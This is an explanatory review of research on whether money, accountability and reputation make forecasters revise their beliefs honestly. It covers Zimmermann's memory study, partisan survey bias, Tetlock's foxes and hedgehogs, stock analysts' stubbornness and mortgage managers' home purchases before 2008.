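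Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, studied how people keep a flattering view of themselves after negative feedback. Participants took an intelligence test and joined groups of ten. They each estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of their group, and then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members. Some gave a new estimate immediately, and others a month later.

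Someone with no idea of her rank starts with an estimate of 50%. Under Bayes' rule, she should raise it to 74% if she ranked above two of the three members, and lower it to 26% if she ranked above only one. The good and bad news are equally strong, and her estimate should be the same a month later, since she has learned nothing more.

Participants who answered immediately took both good and bad news into account. Among those who answered a month later, good news still had its effect, but the effect of bad news had faded. When Zimmermann asked people to recall the feedback, they were also worse at recalling unfavourable feedback. Ordinary forgetting would have affected both kinds equally.

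Paying for accuracy reduced the distortion. People who had received bad news recalled it better when a correct answer was worth much more. Money offered after a month can't restore a lost memory, so at least some of them had apparently retained the bad news but were not bringing it to mind. Or people who remembered nothing may have reasoned, once enough money was at stake, that they would have remembered good news, and so guessed that the news was bad. Either way, they could have corrected their beliefs without new evidence, but did so only when they were paid enough for accuracy.

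If the analyst's memory works like this, her forecast could drift back up from 36% in the months after the failed trial. A bonus for remembering the trial might bring the forecast down again, but a dated note of what happened would do the same and cost much less.

### Partisans who know better

Survey researchers in the United States have long found that supporters of the president's party describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether people believe these answers. Their national surveys in 2004 and 2008 included questions about figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. They paid a random subset of respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer.

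They measured bias by counting wrong answers that suited the respondent's party and subtracting wrong answers that didn't. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the party's favour and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points. In 2008, a third group received no money, only an on-screen message explaining that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible:

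| 2008 survey | Wrong, suits own party | Correct | Wrong, doesn't suit own party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, but the standard errors on the reductions are nearly four points, so either could have a modest advantage. The appeal hardly raised the share of correct answers, because people made fewer mistakes in their party's favour but more in the other direction. A forecaster who knows she leans one way but doesn't know the right answer can likewise become less biased without becoming more accurate.

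Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found much the same in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, using different questions and samples. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. Also paying people for answering "don't know" reduced it further. Anyone sure of their party's answer would have given it and expected to be paid for being correct, so the people who switched to "don't know" had apparently been unsure all along. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

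Payment may have done more than stop cheerleading, meaning answers that people give to support their side but don't believe. Respondents heard about the payment only after they had followed, or ignored, the economic news, so it can't have changed how they took in that news. It could have made them search their memories for longer, drop a lazy rule such as "the other party is in power, so unemployment must be high", or report a figure they had known from the start. Only the last of these is purely a change in what people say. Prior and colleagues count all three as "motivated responding", as distinct from the motivated processing of information as it arrives.

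Their results on knowledge suggest that much of the bias arises when people choose what answer to give. Without incentives, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. Incentives removed that pattern but had no effect on people who knew little. Well-informed partisans apparently had better answers available and didn't give them unless paid to be accurate. This also affects how to read the finding by Kahan and colleagues that able people are more biased on charged questions, since unpaid answers may exaggerate how distorted their beliefs are.

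However, about half the bias remained after payment, and some partisan beliefs are real enough to affect how people spend their money. Prior and colleagues cite Gerber and Huber, who found that consumption rose after elections in areas with many supporters of the winning candidate. Mentioning President Bush in the questions also seemed to roughly halve the effect of incentives, although that difference could have been due to chance.

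Payment is less able to correct a forecast for 2028 than an answer about the current unemployment rate. Nobody knows the 2028 outcome yet, so payment can bring out only what the forecaster privately expects. If the founder privately believes 36% but says 80% to help with fundraising, a large enough accuracy payment should make him more candid. If he has convinced himself of 80%, he will still say 80%, because he expects that answer to earn the payment.

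### Betting on your own ability

In *Overconfident* (Hoelzl and Rustichini, 2005), payment seemed to change people's view of themselves. Participants took a vocabulary test and voted on whether a bonus should go to the better-scoring half of the group or be decided by die rolls that gave each person a 50% chance of winning. Anyone who expected to beat the median should vote for the test. Most people did when the test was easy, or when it was hard but the bonus was imaginary. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% voted for it.

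In Bet On It, Caplan took this as a counterexample to the view that incentives don't change irrational beliefs, and added that people seemed to overcorrect. If money turns overconfident people into underconfident ones, it makes them more cautious but no better at judging themselves.

The effect may not be reliable either. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the condition with a hard test and real money online, using word analogies instead of vocabulary, and 74% voted for the test. In a second group, where the lottery also had a fixed number of winners, 72% voted for the test. Participants answered about 13 of the 20 questions correctly, compared with about 7 in the original hard test and 16 in the easy one, so the new test may not have been hard enough to discourage them. Protte had no unpaid group for comparison, so the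 replication can't show how payment affects confidence, but given its results we can't safely assume that real money makes people humbler.

A 74% vote for the test doesn't prove overconfidence. Suppose half the participants are skilled and always get a sample question right, while the others get it right half the time. Three quarters of the group will answer correctly, and each of them has a two-thirds chance of being skilled, so they should all prefer the test to a coin toss, even though only half the group can win. Protte's participants did use the sample questions this way. The share voting for the test rose from 10% among those who got none of three right to 83% among those who got all three.

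Even among those who predicted a score no better than the group's average, 41% voted for the test, and some test voters explained that they wanted control over the result. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people like betting on themselves to do well and dislike betting on themselves to do badly. This complicates Tabarrok's view of a bet as a sign of honest belief. A founder may bet on his own product partly because he enjoys backing himself, and one who refuses to bet against it may still doubt that it will work.

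### When more money doesn't help

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people make errors of judgment because the stakes are too low. They raised the usual laboratory payment a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The participants were 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget can cover payments that large. The higher payment led people to spend 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved very little or not at all, and it did not come close to removing the bias on any of the tasks.

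One of the four errors Enke and colleagues studied was base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something was before the evidence arrived. In the example of the disease that one patient in five has, someone who makes this error treats sickness and health as equally likely beforehand and reads a positive result as a 75% chance of sickness instead of 43%. Studying the result for longer won't help someone who doesn't think to ask how many patients are sick. Another error was failure of contingent thinking, or not reasoning through what would follow if something were true. An analyst who never asks how a flawed design would have performed in the trial makes a similar mistake, and a larger bonus may only make her study the prototype more closely.

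The Nairobi study concerns honest error, because nobody in it had a reason to want a particular answer. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, gave people such a reason. Participants looked at charts of past prices and predicted a later price. Some would earn more if that price was high and others if it was low, and everyone could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher ones, even though hedging would have led a cautious person to predict lower ones. Mayraz found that the bias was no smaller when the accuracy bonus was larger.

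Fear can also lead to wishful thinking. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to identify visual patterns. Participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. In the 2019 version of the paper, higher pay for accuracy did not significantly reduce this bias. In the later experiments, higher pay reduced it only where mental effort could make the pattern less ambiguous.

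That condition fits most of the other results. A partisan can search her memory for the unemployment rate, and a participant in Zimmermann's experiment can try to recall her feedback. Someone guessing next month's price from a chart has no more information to find, so a hopeful reading persists however much she is paid for accuracy. By this reasoning, a stake in accuracy should help the founder most when he can run another trial or reread the test data, and least when he can only guess whether customers will want the machine in 2028.

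Sports fans are a useful test because they care about the result, forecast often and soon learn whether they were right. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected weekly predictions from American football fans through the 2008 season and paid for accuracy. Despite the payment and quick feedback, fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and just as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. This result contrasts with Taleb's examples of good judgment, such as dentists and weather forecasters, which suggest that quick feedback produces expertise.

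Fans who keep predicting wins for their own team when paid for accuracy may value loyalty more than the money. In *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey offered fans either $5 or $50 for correctly picking the winner of a single game. Some predicted a game involving their favourite team, while others predicted a game between teams they were neutral about. Even for $50, fans were much more likely than neutral participants to pick the favourite team. The optimism was also strong among those whose later answers suggested they believed their predictions. This is some of the best evidence that payment can leave a sincere motivated belief in place, although $50 is a small sum to a lifelong fan.

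### Markets that run on play money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, found that real-money and play-money markets were about equally accurate on 208 professional football games. They compared prices on TradeSports, where people traded for real money, with prices on NewsFutures, where people traded for play money. If financial loss is what disciplines forecasters, the real-money prices should have been clearly more accurate.

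One explanation is the filter that Beygelzimer and colleagues described, in which money passes from bad forecasters to good ones, and which works with play money as well as real money. Play money may even have an advantage, because traders can get rich in points only by forecasting well, whereas rich traders in a real-money market may have made their money elsewhere. Players also had their reputations at stake, since they could see who was winning.

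Play-money markets may do unusually well on football because fans already follow injuries and form for pleasure. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sport. Money may matter more on those questions because it pays people to find information they wouldn't seek out for fun. That would improve accuracy without requiring any trader to read unwelcome evidence more fairly. Neither kind of market can quickly penalize forecasters for errors on questions that nobody can score soon, such as long-range questions about AI.

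### Having to explain yourself

Most forecasters have to explain their forecasts to a boss or a client rather than being graded by a scoring rule. Psychologists call the expectation of having to give reasons *accountability*. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability could reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The effect depended on whom people had to answer to, when they learned they would have to, and whether they had to defend their method or their result.

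Accountability helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify how they reached it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People also shouldn't know the audience's views, so that they can't prepare by guessing the answer it prefers. Their safest preparation is then to imagine objections from several directions and answer them, which makes them examine their own reasoning while they can still change their minds.

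When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view, often without much further thought. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to put extra effort into defending what they said, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. In one experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, some participants gave their opinions on controversial issues before writing down their thoughts, and others wrote down their thoughts first. Participants who expected to justify themselves to a stranger considered more sides of the issue if they had not yet committed to an opinion. Those who had already committed produced more one-sided arguments for their opinion.

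How people take in evidence also depends on when they learn that they will have to justify their conclusions, as Kunda's review had found. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock had participants read about a murder case, with the evidence of guilt either first or last. People usually gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not, but those who learned it only afterward were as swayed by the order as people who were never told. They had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier, and trying harder couldn't change that interpretation.

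Asking people to defend their method can also limit escalation of commitment. Simonson and Staw had business students invest in a product, told them it had done badly, and let them decide how much more to invest. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision invested less than those who expected to be judged on how it turned out. People judged only on the result can still hope that one more investment will rescue it, but people who must defend their method need a better reason for the next investment than the money they have already lost.

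Making people accountable doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Like the students in Nairobi, accountable people try harder, but the effort may not help if they don't know the right rule, and it can even do harm. In experiments that Lerner and Tetlock review, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details about a person because they were trying to use all the information they were given.

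The critic who has said for years that the product will never work faces almost the worst conditions on this list. He has already committed himself in public, he knows what his followers think, and they care more about his answer than how he reached it. The founder is in much the same position with his investors. The analyst's firm could give her better conditions by assigning a reviewer whose opinion of the company she doesn't know. Before the trial, the reviewer could ask her to explain how likely a sound design would be to pass and how likely a flawed one would be. If the firm waits until she has published her 80% forecast and the prototype has failed, the same questions may lead her to look for faults in the trial.

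Much of this research used students. Their income did not depend on seeming consistent, and they would probably never again see the experimenter they answered to, whereas professional forecasters have to face the same clients the next quarter.

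## How professional forecasters revise after being wrong, and what admitting it costs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and waiting to see what happened. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to Collins. A question might offer three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

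Such ratings show whether an expert was right, but not how far she should revise her views if she was wrong. To find that out, Tetlock also asked the experts beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the forces at work was correct, how likely it was if the main rival view was correct, and how confident they were in their own view. The analyst's answers before the prototype trial were 90%, 30% and 80%. After the event, Tetlock asked the experts again how confident they were. He used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should have revised her confidence, then worked out how much of that revision she had made.

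The benchmark came from the experts' own numbers, so an expert who revised too little couldn't say that someone else had misjudged the evidence. She may have had private information that justified a smaller revision, but it would be odd if experts got such information mainly after their forecasts turned out wrong.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock sorted the experts using a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many smaller things, distrust grand theories and combine ideas that may conflict. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, gives the share of the owed revision that each group made:

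| | After a wrong forecast | After a right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |

The failed trial should lower the analyst's confidence from 80% to 36%. If she revised like the average fox, she would stop at about 54%, and if she revised like the average hedgehog, at about 72%. A successful trial should raise her confidence to 92%. The fox would then reach 87% and the hedgehog 90%.

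Foxes revised too little by the same proportion whether they had been right or wrong, which could reflect caution about all evidence. Hedgehogs made about four times as much of the required revision after a success as after a failure. Some of that gap could be honest error, because a confident forecaster's failures are stronger evidence than her successes, and people tend to underreact to strong evidence. But the formula from Augenblick and colleagues' card experiment implies a much smaller gap, with the analyst making about 73% of the required revision after a failure and 90% after a success. Some hedgehogs even became more confident after a miss, which caution can't explain.

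The difference matters more when results are mixed. Suppose the analyst sees one pass and then one failure, which together should lower her confidence in her theory from 80% to 63%. A fox would end up at about 65%, close to the right answer even though both of her revisions were too small. A hedgehog would end up at about 83%, more confident than when she started.

Hedgehogs, the more stubborn forecasters, can still forecast well as a group. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes', because the hedgehogs' more extreme errors partly cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes.

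The experts had little reason to mislead Tetlock, since they were answering a survey and, as Collins notes, faced no serious stakes or public shaming. Strategic statements are therefore a weak explanation for the hedgehogs' answers, unless they told Tetlock the same thing they told everyone else. For the same reason, we can't learn from the study whether experts would revise more if money depended on their accuracy, as Caplan expected.

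The hedgehogs may have had a social stake in their theories. In *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, Tetlock said hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements, whose other members help them find excuses when events go against them.

Foxes can be too willing to revise. Tetlock had some experts break a question into detailed scenarios, such as the different ways Quebec might or might not leave Canada, and give a probability to each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. Imagining a scenario in detail had made it seem more likely, so the foxes revised their views a long way without any new evidence. Even after they adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

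### Seven ways to explain a miss

*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), describes political advisers in the 1980s who had been badly wrong about the Soviet Union. Conservatives had been sure it was permanent, and liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, both sides explained away their mistakes. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people learn nothing from events because they can fit any outcome to what they already believed.

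In his study of experts, Tetlock catalogued seven defences, which LeCompte lists. Most of them are sometimes legitimate:

| Defence | What the analyst might say | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The test wasn't fair | I said it would pass if they used the new motor, and they didn't. | She stated the condition beforehand, and it wasn't met. |
| An outside shock | The supplier sent a cracked part. | The shock would have made a sound design fail as surely as a flawed one. |
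| Almost right | It missed the target by 1%. | Narrow misses are better evidence for her theory than wide ones. |
| Only the timing was off | It will pass next year. | Her theory predicted the event but not its date. |
| Nobody could have known | Prototype trials are a lottery. | She had said beforehand that the trial would reveal little. |
| The right mistake | Missing a breakthrough would have been worse. | She is defending a decision, not a probability. |
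| Bad luck | One-in-ten chances do come up. | Never as a reason to revise less than Bayes' rule requires. |

Bad luck is different because the calculation already allows for it. The analyst gave a sound design a 10% chance of failing, which is why her confidence should fall to 36% and not to zero. If she cites bad luck as a reason to stay at 80%, she is counting that 10% twice.

The "almost right" defence can be a good one, but a forecaster who claims credit for narrow misses has to accept a larger penalty for wide ones. Suppose a sound design has an 8% chance of failing narrowly and a 2% chance of failing badly, while a flawed design has a 14% chance of failing narrowly and a 56% chance of failing badly. An analyst who was 80% confident that a design was sound should drop to about 70% after a narrow failure and to 12.5% after a bad one. She should also give her rivals credit for their narrow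 misses. Tetlock's experts often said that their own forecasts had nearly come true, but Collins reports that almost none of them made this allowance for other people's failed predictions.

A forecaster who said that a currency was overvalued, but not when it would fall, can reasonably blame timing. That defence doesn't work for a forecast with a date, and it gets weaker each time a forecaster uses it. If a second, similar trial also fails, the analyst's confidence should be down to about 8%. Some hedgehogs complained that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period to reveal the long-term trends they had identified. But their ideologies differed so much that only a few could be right.

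Experts can also argue endlessly about whether a condition was met. The economist John Cochrane had defended hedgehogs as good at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied that this claim would be very hard to test. If a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always insist that it wasn't quite the policy she meant. They also saw no evidence that experts are better at predicting policy changes than at predicting their consequences.

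In the WNYC interview, Tetlock illustrates the "right mistake" with an expert who wrongly predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction, then argued that overestimating the weapons was better than underestimating them. That argument could justify precautions, but it has no bearing on how likely the weapons were to exist. If the expert deliberately overstated the probability to encourage caution, the forecast was a strategic statement.

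Tetlock tested whether the defences could explain the hedgehogs' worse record. LeCompte reports that partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, because they had more misses than the foxes, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap. The hedgehogs also argued that evidence against an established belief should have to meet a high standard. This is reasonable, but a forecaster who applies the standard fairly should still revise the belief when the contrary evidence is good, and hedgehogs responded less than foxes did to the quality of the evidence.

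An expert who misremembers her forecast may not need a defence. Tetlock's experts recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Suppose the analyst comes to believe she gave a sound design a 70% chance of passing, instead of 90%. She will then think the failure should have lowered her confidence to 63%, not 36%, and may feel she has revised enough when she has made less than half the revision she should have.

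### Stock analysts who disagree with their peers

Stock analysts publish their forecasts for a living and find out every three months how they did. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, studied about 130,000 cases between 1990 and 2008 in which an analyst at a brokerage house forecast a company's earnings for the year, saw its results for one quarter, and then revised the yearly forecast. They focused particularly on analysts who had disagreed with most of their peers and been wrong.

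In their example, the median forecast for a company's first quarter is $1.00 a share. Analyst B agrees with it and forecasts $4.00 for the year. Analyst A is more optimistic and forecasts $1.10 for the quarter and $4.40 for the year. The company then earns $0.90. Replacing the first-quarter forecasts with the actual result lowers A's yearly forecast by $0.20 and B's by $0.10, even if neither changes her mind about the rest of the year. B then cuts another $0.06 and publishes $3.84. A cuts only another $0.01 and publishes $4.19, although she made the larger error.

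The data show the same pattern. For each extra dollar of surprise, analysts whose forecasts matched the consensus changed their yearly forecasts by about 57 cents. Those who had been one standard deviation from the consensus in the wrong direction changed theirs by about 38 cents, a third less. (The standard deviation measures the spread of analysts' forecasts for the company.) The comparison accounts for the size of each analyst's error, so the difference isn't just due to outliers having more to correct.

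Outliers seem to be stubborn only after larger surprises. The same estimates imply that after a surprise smaller than about 0.17% of the share price, an outlier who had been wrong revised slightly *more* than an analyst at the consensus who had been equally wrong. That looks a little like the honest mistake of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones, though it doesn't explain why outliers would be more prone to it than their colleagues.

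Analyst A might have been right to hold out if she knew something her peers didn't. Beshears and Milkman cite Clement and Tse's finding that forecasts far from the consensus are more accurate on average. To test whether analysts with such forecasts had better information, Beshears and Milkman recalculated their forecasts as if these analysts had responded to surprises as strongly as those at the consensus. The recalculated forecasts were more accurate, and the outliers would have done best by responding slightly more strongly than their peers. Some may have had good private information, but as a group they didn't have enough to justify holding out.

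Pressure from investment bankers is another possible explanation. In 2002 and 2003, American regulators found that financial firms' banking divisions had improperly influenced analysts, and firms then separated the two. Overall, analysts were about as stubborn after this change as before it. Pessimists surprised by good results were also about as stubborn as optimists surprised by bad ones, though bankers presumably had little reason to encourage the pessimists. But banking pressure should matter most for optimists facing bad results, and for them the estimated effect halved after the change and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. That estimate is imprecise, so banking pressure may have played some part.

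Years of experience made no significant difference, although in Prendergast and Stole's model veterans should be the most reluctant to revise.

Clients don't seem to reward analysts for sticking to their views. Every year, *Institutional Investor* magazine surveys clients and honours about 380 analysts, who tend to be better paid. Between 1998 and 2007, analysts who more often stuck to wrong, out-of-consensus forecasts were slightly less likely to be honoured. An analyst with no previous award and average stubbornness had a 4.0% chance, and one standard deviation more stubbornness lowered that by 0.3 percentage points. The penalty was about the same when holding out had made the analyst's later forecast more accurate, so clients apparently didn't give analysts credit for being proved right.

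Clients did not seem to mind bold forecasts that turned out wrong. When Beshears and Milkman separated making such a forecast from sticking to it, their estimates implied that a wrong, out-of-consensus forecast was associated with more recognition from clients if the analyst then revised it, and slightly less if she didn't. This suggests that an analyst who wants to impress clients should make bold forecasts and revise them when the results go against her.

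Beshears and Milkman call this part of their work exploratory. Awards are only one measure of what analysts gain, since analysts are also paid for the trading commissions they bring in. Still, if clients rewarded stubbornness, we would expect stubborn analysts to win more awards, not fewer. Beshears and Milkman favour escalation of commitment as an explanation but acknowledge that outliers may also give too much weight to their private information, give too little to earnings announcements, or stay too close to their earlier forecasts.

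### First impressions that last a career

Forecasters can also cling to old evidence when they have no public position to defend. Christoffersen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experience Effects on Wall Street vs. Main Street*, studied 330 German finance professionals who answered a monthly survey between 2003 and 2017. They predicted where the DAX, the main German share index, would stand six months later. The organizers published the results anonymously and didn't pay participants, so the professionals had little reason to misreport their beliefs.

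Professional forecasters in the survey expected higher returns from the DAX if it had done well during their own careers, even though they could all look up its full history. They gave the most weight to their first year in the industry. After four years, that first year made up 50% of the experience that shaped their forecasts. After 21 years, the typical career length in the survey, it still made up 28%, compared with less than 5% if every year had counted equally.

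Suppose someone started work in a year when the index fell by 40%, roughly as it did in 2008, and then saw twenty years of gains of 8% a year. The average return over those 21 years is a gain of nearly 6%. If the first year gets 28% of the weight and the other years share the rest equally, the average is a loss of about 5%. Christoffersen and colleagues estimate that the pessimism from such a start could take more than 45 years to disappear, by which time most people would have retired.

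Christoffersen and colleagues also looked at all the returns the same professionals had lived through since early adulthood, whether or not they were working in finance at the time. Here, recent years had the most influence. Something about working in finance seemed to make the influence of early experience last.

In one experiment, 741 American investors each saw ten random results from a risky asset, one at a time, and then decided how much to invest in it. While watching the results, one group predicted the asset's next value, a second predicted what other participants would forecast, and a third recalled the previous value. All ten results were equally informative, so each should have carried 10% of the weight in the final decision.

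Participants who predicted the asset's value gave 68% of the weight to the first five results and about 1% to the last. In the other two groups, the weights did not differ significantly from equal. Predicting the value was therefore enough to make people underreact to later evidence.

These participants gave more weight to results they had predicted well than to results that surprised them, whether the surprise was good or bad. Christoffersen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever has worked and learn little about the alternatives. A forecaster who finds an approach that seems to work early on may stop looking for a better one.

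The participants had no careers or public records to protect, and they hadn't yet invested in the asset when they made their predictions. All three groups earned money for doing their tasks well, but the payments worked differently in each group, which may have affected the results. Even so, the experiment suggests that forecasters can discount surprising evidence without wanting any particular answer to be true. An analyst who saw many successful trials in their first year might likewise treat a later failure as a blip.

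### What an admission costs

A forecaster who has privately changed her mind still has to decide whether to say so. Gardner and Tetlock argue that famous pundits have good reason to avoid having their accuracy measured. A pundit who does badly in an open forecasting contest loses her reputation, and even one who does fairly well may lose some of it, because she is unlikely to be as good as her followers imagine. Senior people in companies face a similar risk if a contest reveals that they barely outperform their assistants. The safest strategy is to sound bold without making a claim that anyone can check. LeCompte reports that forecasters who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident, so the people with the most reputation to lose may also be those who most need their accuracy measured.

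Beshears and Milkman cite experiments by McKenzie and Amin suggesting that people may consider forecasters more competent for making extreme predictions, even when the predictions are wrong. This judgment can be sensible. Suppose one forecaster predicts snow on a Monday in May and another predicts normal weather. Monday is dry, but it snows on Tuesday. The second forecaster was right about Monday, but the first clearly knew something about the coming snow. She can admit she was wrong about Monday and still get credit for that.

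People also take consistency as a sign of ability. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, used a model and an experiment to show that people value consistency in others, which leads people to behave more consistently. As in Prendergast and Stole's model, inferring ability from consistency makes sense while the audience can't yet see who is right, but it gives forecasters a reason to keep quiet about new information.

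Once a mistake is public, admitting it may be better than refusing to. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 published scientists for *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*. They asked about imagined cases in which other researchers failed to reproduce a scientist's finding. The respondents overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt the scientist's reputation, and admitting the error did less harm than not admitting it.

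These results are compatible if the harm an admission does to a forecaster's reputation depends on what the audience already knows. A forecaster with private doubts reveals a possible mistake by changing her forecast. After a public failure, the audience already knows about the mistake, so her revision can only show whether she has learned from it. The awards for stock analysts fit this explanation, because clients can see a company's earnings for themselves. The explanation also suggests that the analyst has less to lose by cutting her forecast after a widely reported trial than after a private conversation with an engineer. But scientists judging an imagined colleague and investors rating an analyst have reasons to care about accuracy. The critic's followers may care more about hearing that the product will never work, and they might not forgive him for admitting that it does.

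Scientists who disagree sometimes run a study together, which is called adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree beforehand on a fair test of their competing predictions, which should make the result harder to explain away. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

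Some cases may have called for little revision. The projects seldom produced a clear winner, and arbiters who had overseen them said the results tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. One scholar did make a difficult admission, reporting that an analytical choice by the scholar's own team was partly responsible for the team's disagreement with the existing model.

More suspiciously, none of the scholars said the results had favoured their opponents, and five complained that their opponents hadn't revised their views enough. A result that favours one side must count against the other, so if both sides had judged the results fairly and been equally willing to answer the survey, some scholars should have said they had come off worse. Isch and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may persist even under these conditions. But they contacted 87 people, and those whose theories did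 well may have been more willing to reply. The survey also relied on the scholars' own accounts and included no one who had abandoned a collaboration.

Most of the scholars who took part reported little or no conflict, many thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. One advised others to write down their predictions and "conditional beliefs" before they start, as Tetlock had asked his political experts to do. Isch and colleagues think such records would make it harder for scholars to cling to a theory after the evidence has gone against it.

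## Do insiders and founders believe their own forecasts?

If insiders and founders don't believe their own public forecasts, what they do with their own money should give them away.

### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans and sold the bundles to investors (securitisation). House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people concluded afterwards that insiders had seen the crash coming and kept selling because their bonuses depended on it. If so, insiders expressed optimism for strategic reasons, without believing it.

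Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking up the insiders' own homes. They drew 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. Of these, 161 worked for firms that issued the securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and, like the managers, earned more during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages.

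A manager who foresaw a crash could have sold a home in 2004–2006, or at least not bought another. Cheng and colleagues set first homes aside, since people often buy those for family reasons, and counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive ones. Adding up the yearly rates for the three years gives these totals:

| Per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
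|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 9 | 13 | 11 |

The managers bought more and sold less. The gap was clearest in 2005, when the managers made 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners and the analysts made 7. That difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, but the gap between the managers and the lawyers could have been chance. The gap between the managers and the analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices swung much more than in New York, though few people in the sample lived there.

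Cheng and colleagues also calculated how each person would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Trading after that date hurt all three groups. After adjustment for age, it cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts and 1.8 points more than the lawyers, though only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant.

The average price of the managers' homes rose from 3.2 times the buyer's income in 2000–2003 to 3.4 times in 2004–2006, about the same increase as among the analysts. This is evidence against the possibility that the managers knew a crash was coming but bought nice houses because they had the bonuses to pay for them. If they had expected the bonuses to stop, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. They also typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and showed no preference for states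 where a borrower can walk away from a mortgage cheaply, so they don't appear to have left more of the risk with their lenders.

The managers' salaries already depended on housing, so even a manager who merely had doubts about prices had more reason than a stock analyst to keep his savings out of property.

Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against homebuilders' shares. They think this probably doesn't explain much, because such bets were costly and tracked house prices poorly. A minority may also have seen the crash coming without it showing in the averages, since at least 88% of the homeowning managers made no such home purchase in 2005.

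We also can't learn much from the managers' homes about what they thought of subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit. Lawsuits later uncovered messages in which people in the business called the securities garbage. A manager could have misled customers about a particular security while believing that house prices in general would hold up. Cheng and colleagues say much the same in a summary of their work, writing that if Wall Street knowingly relaxed lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider crash.

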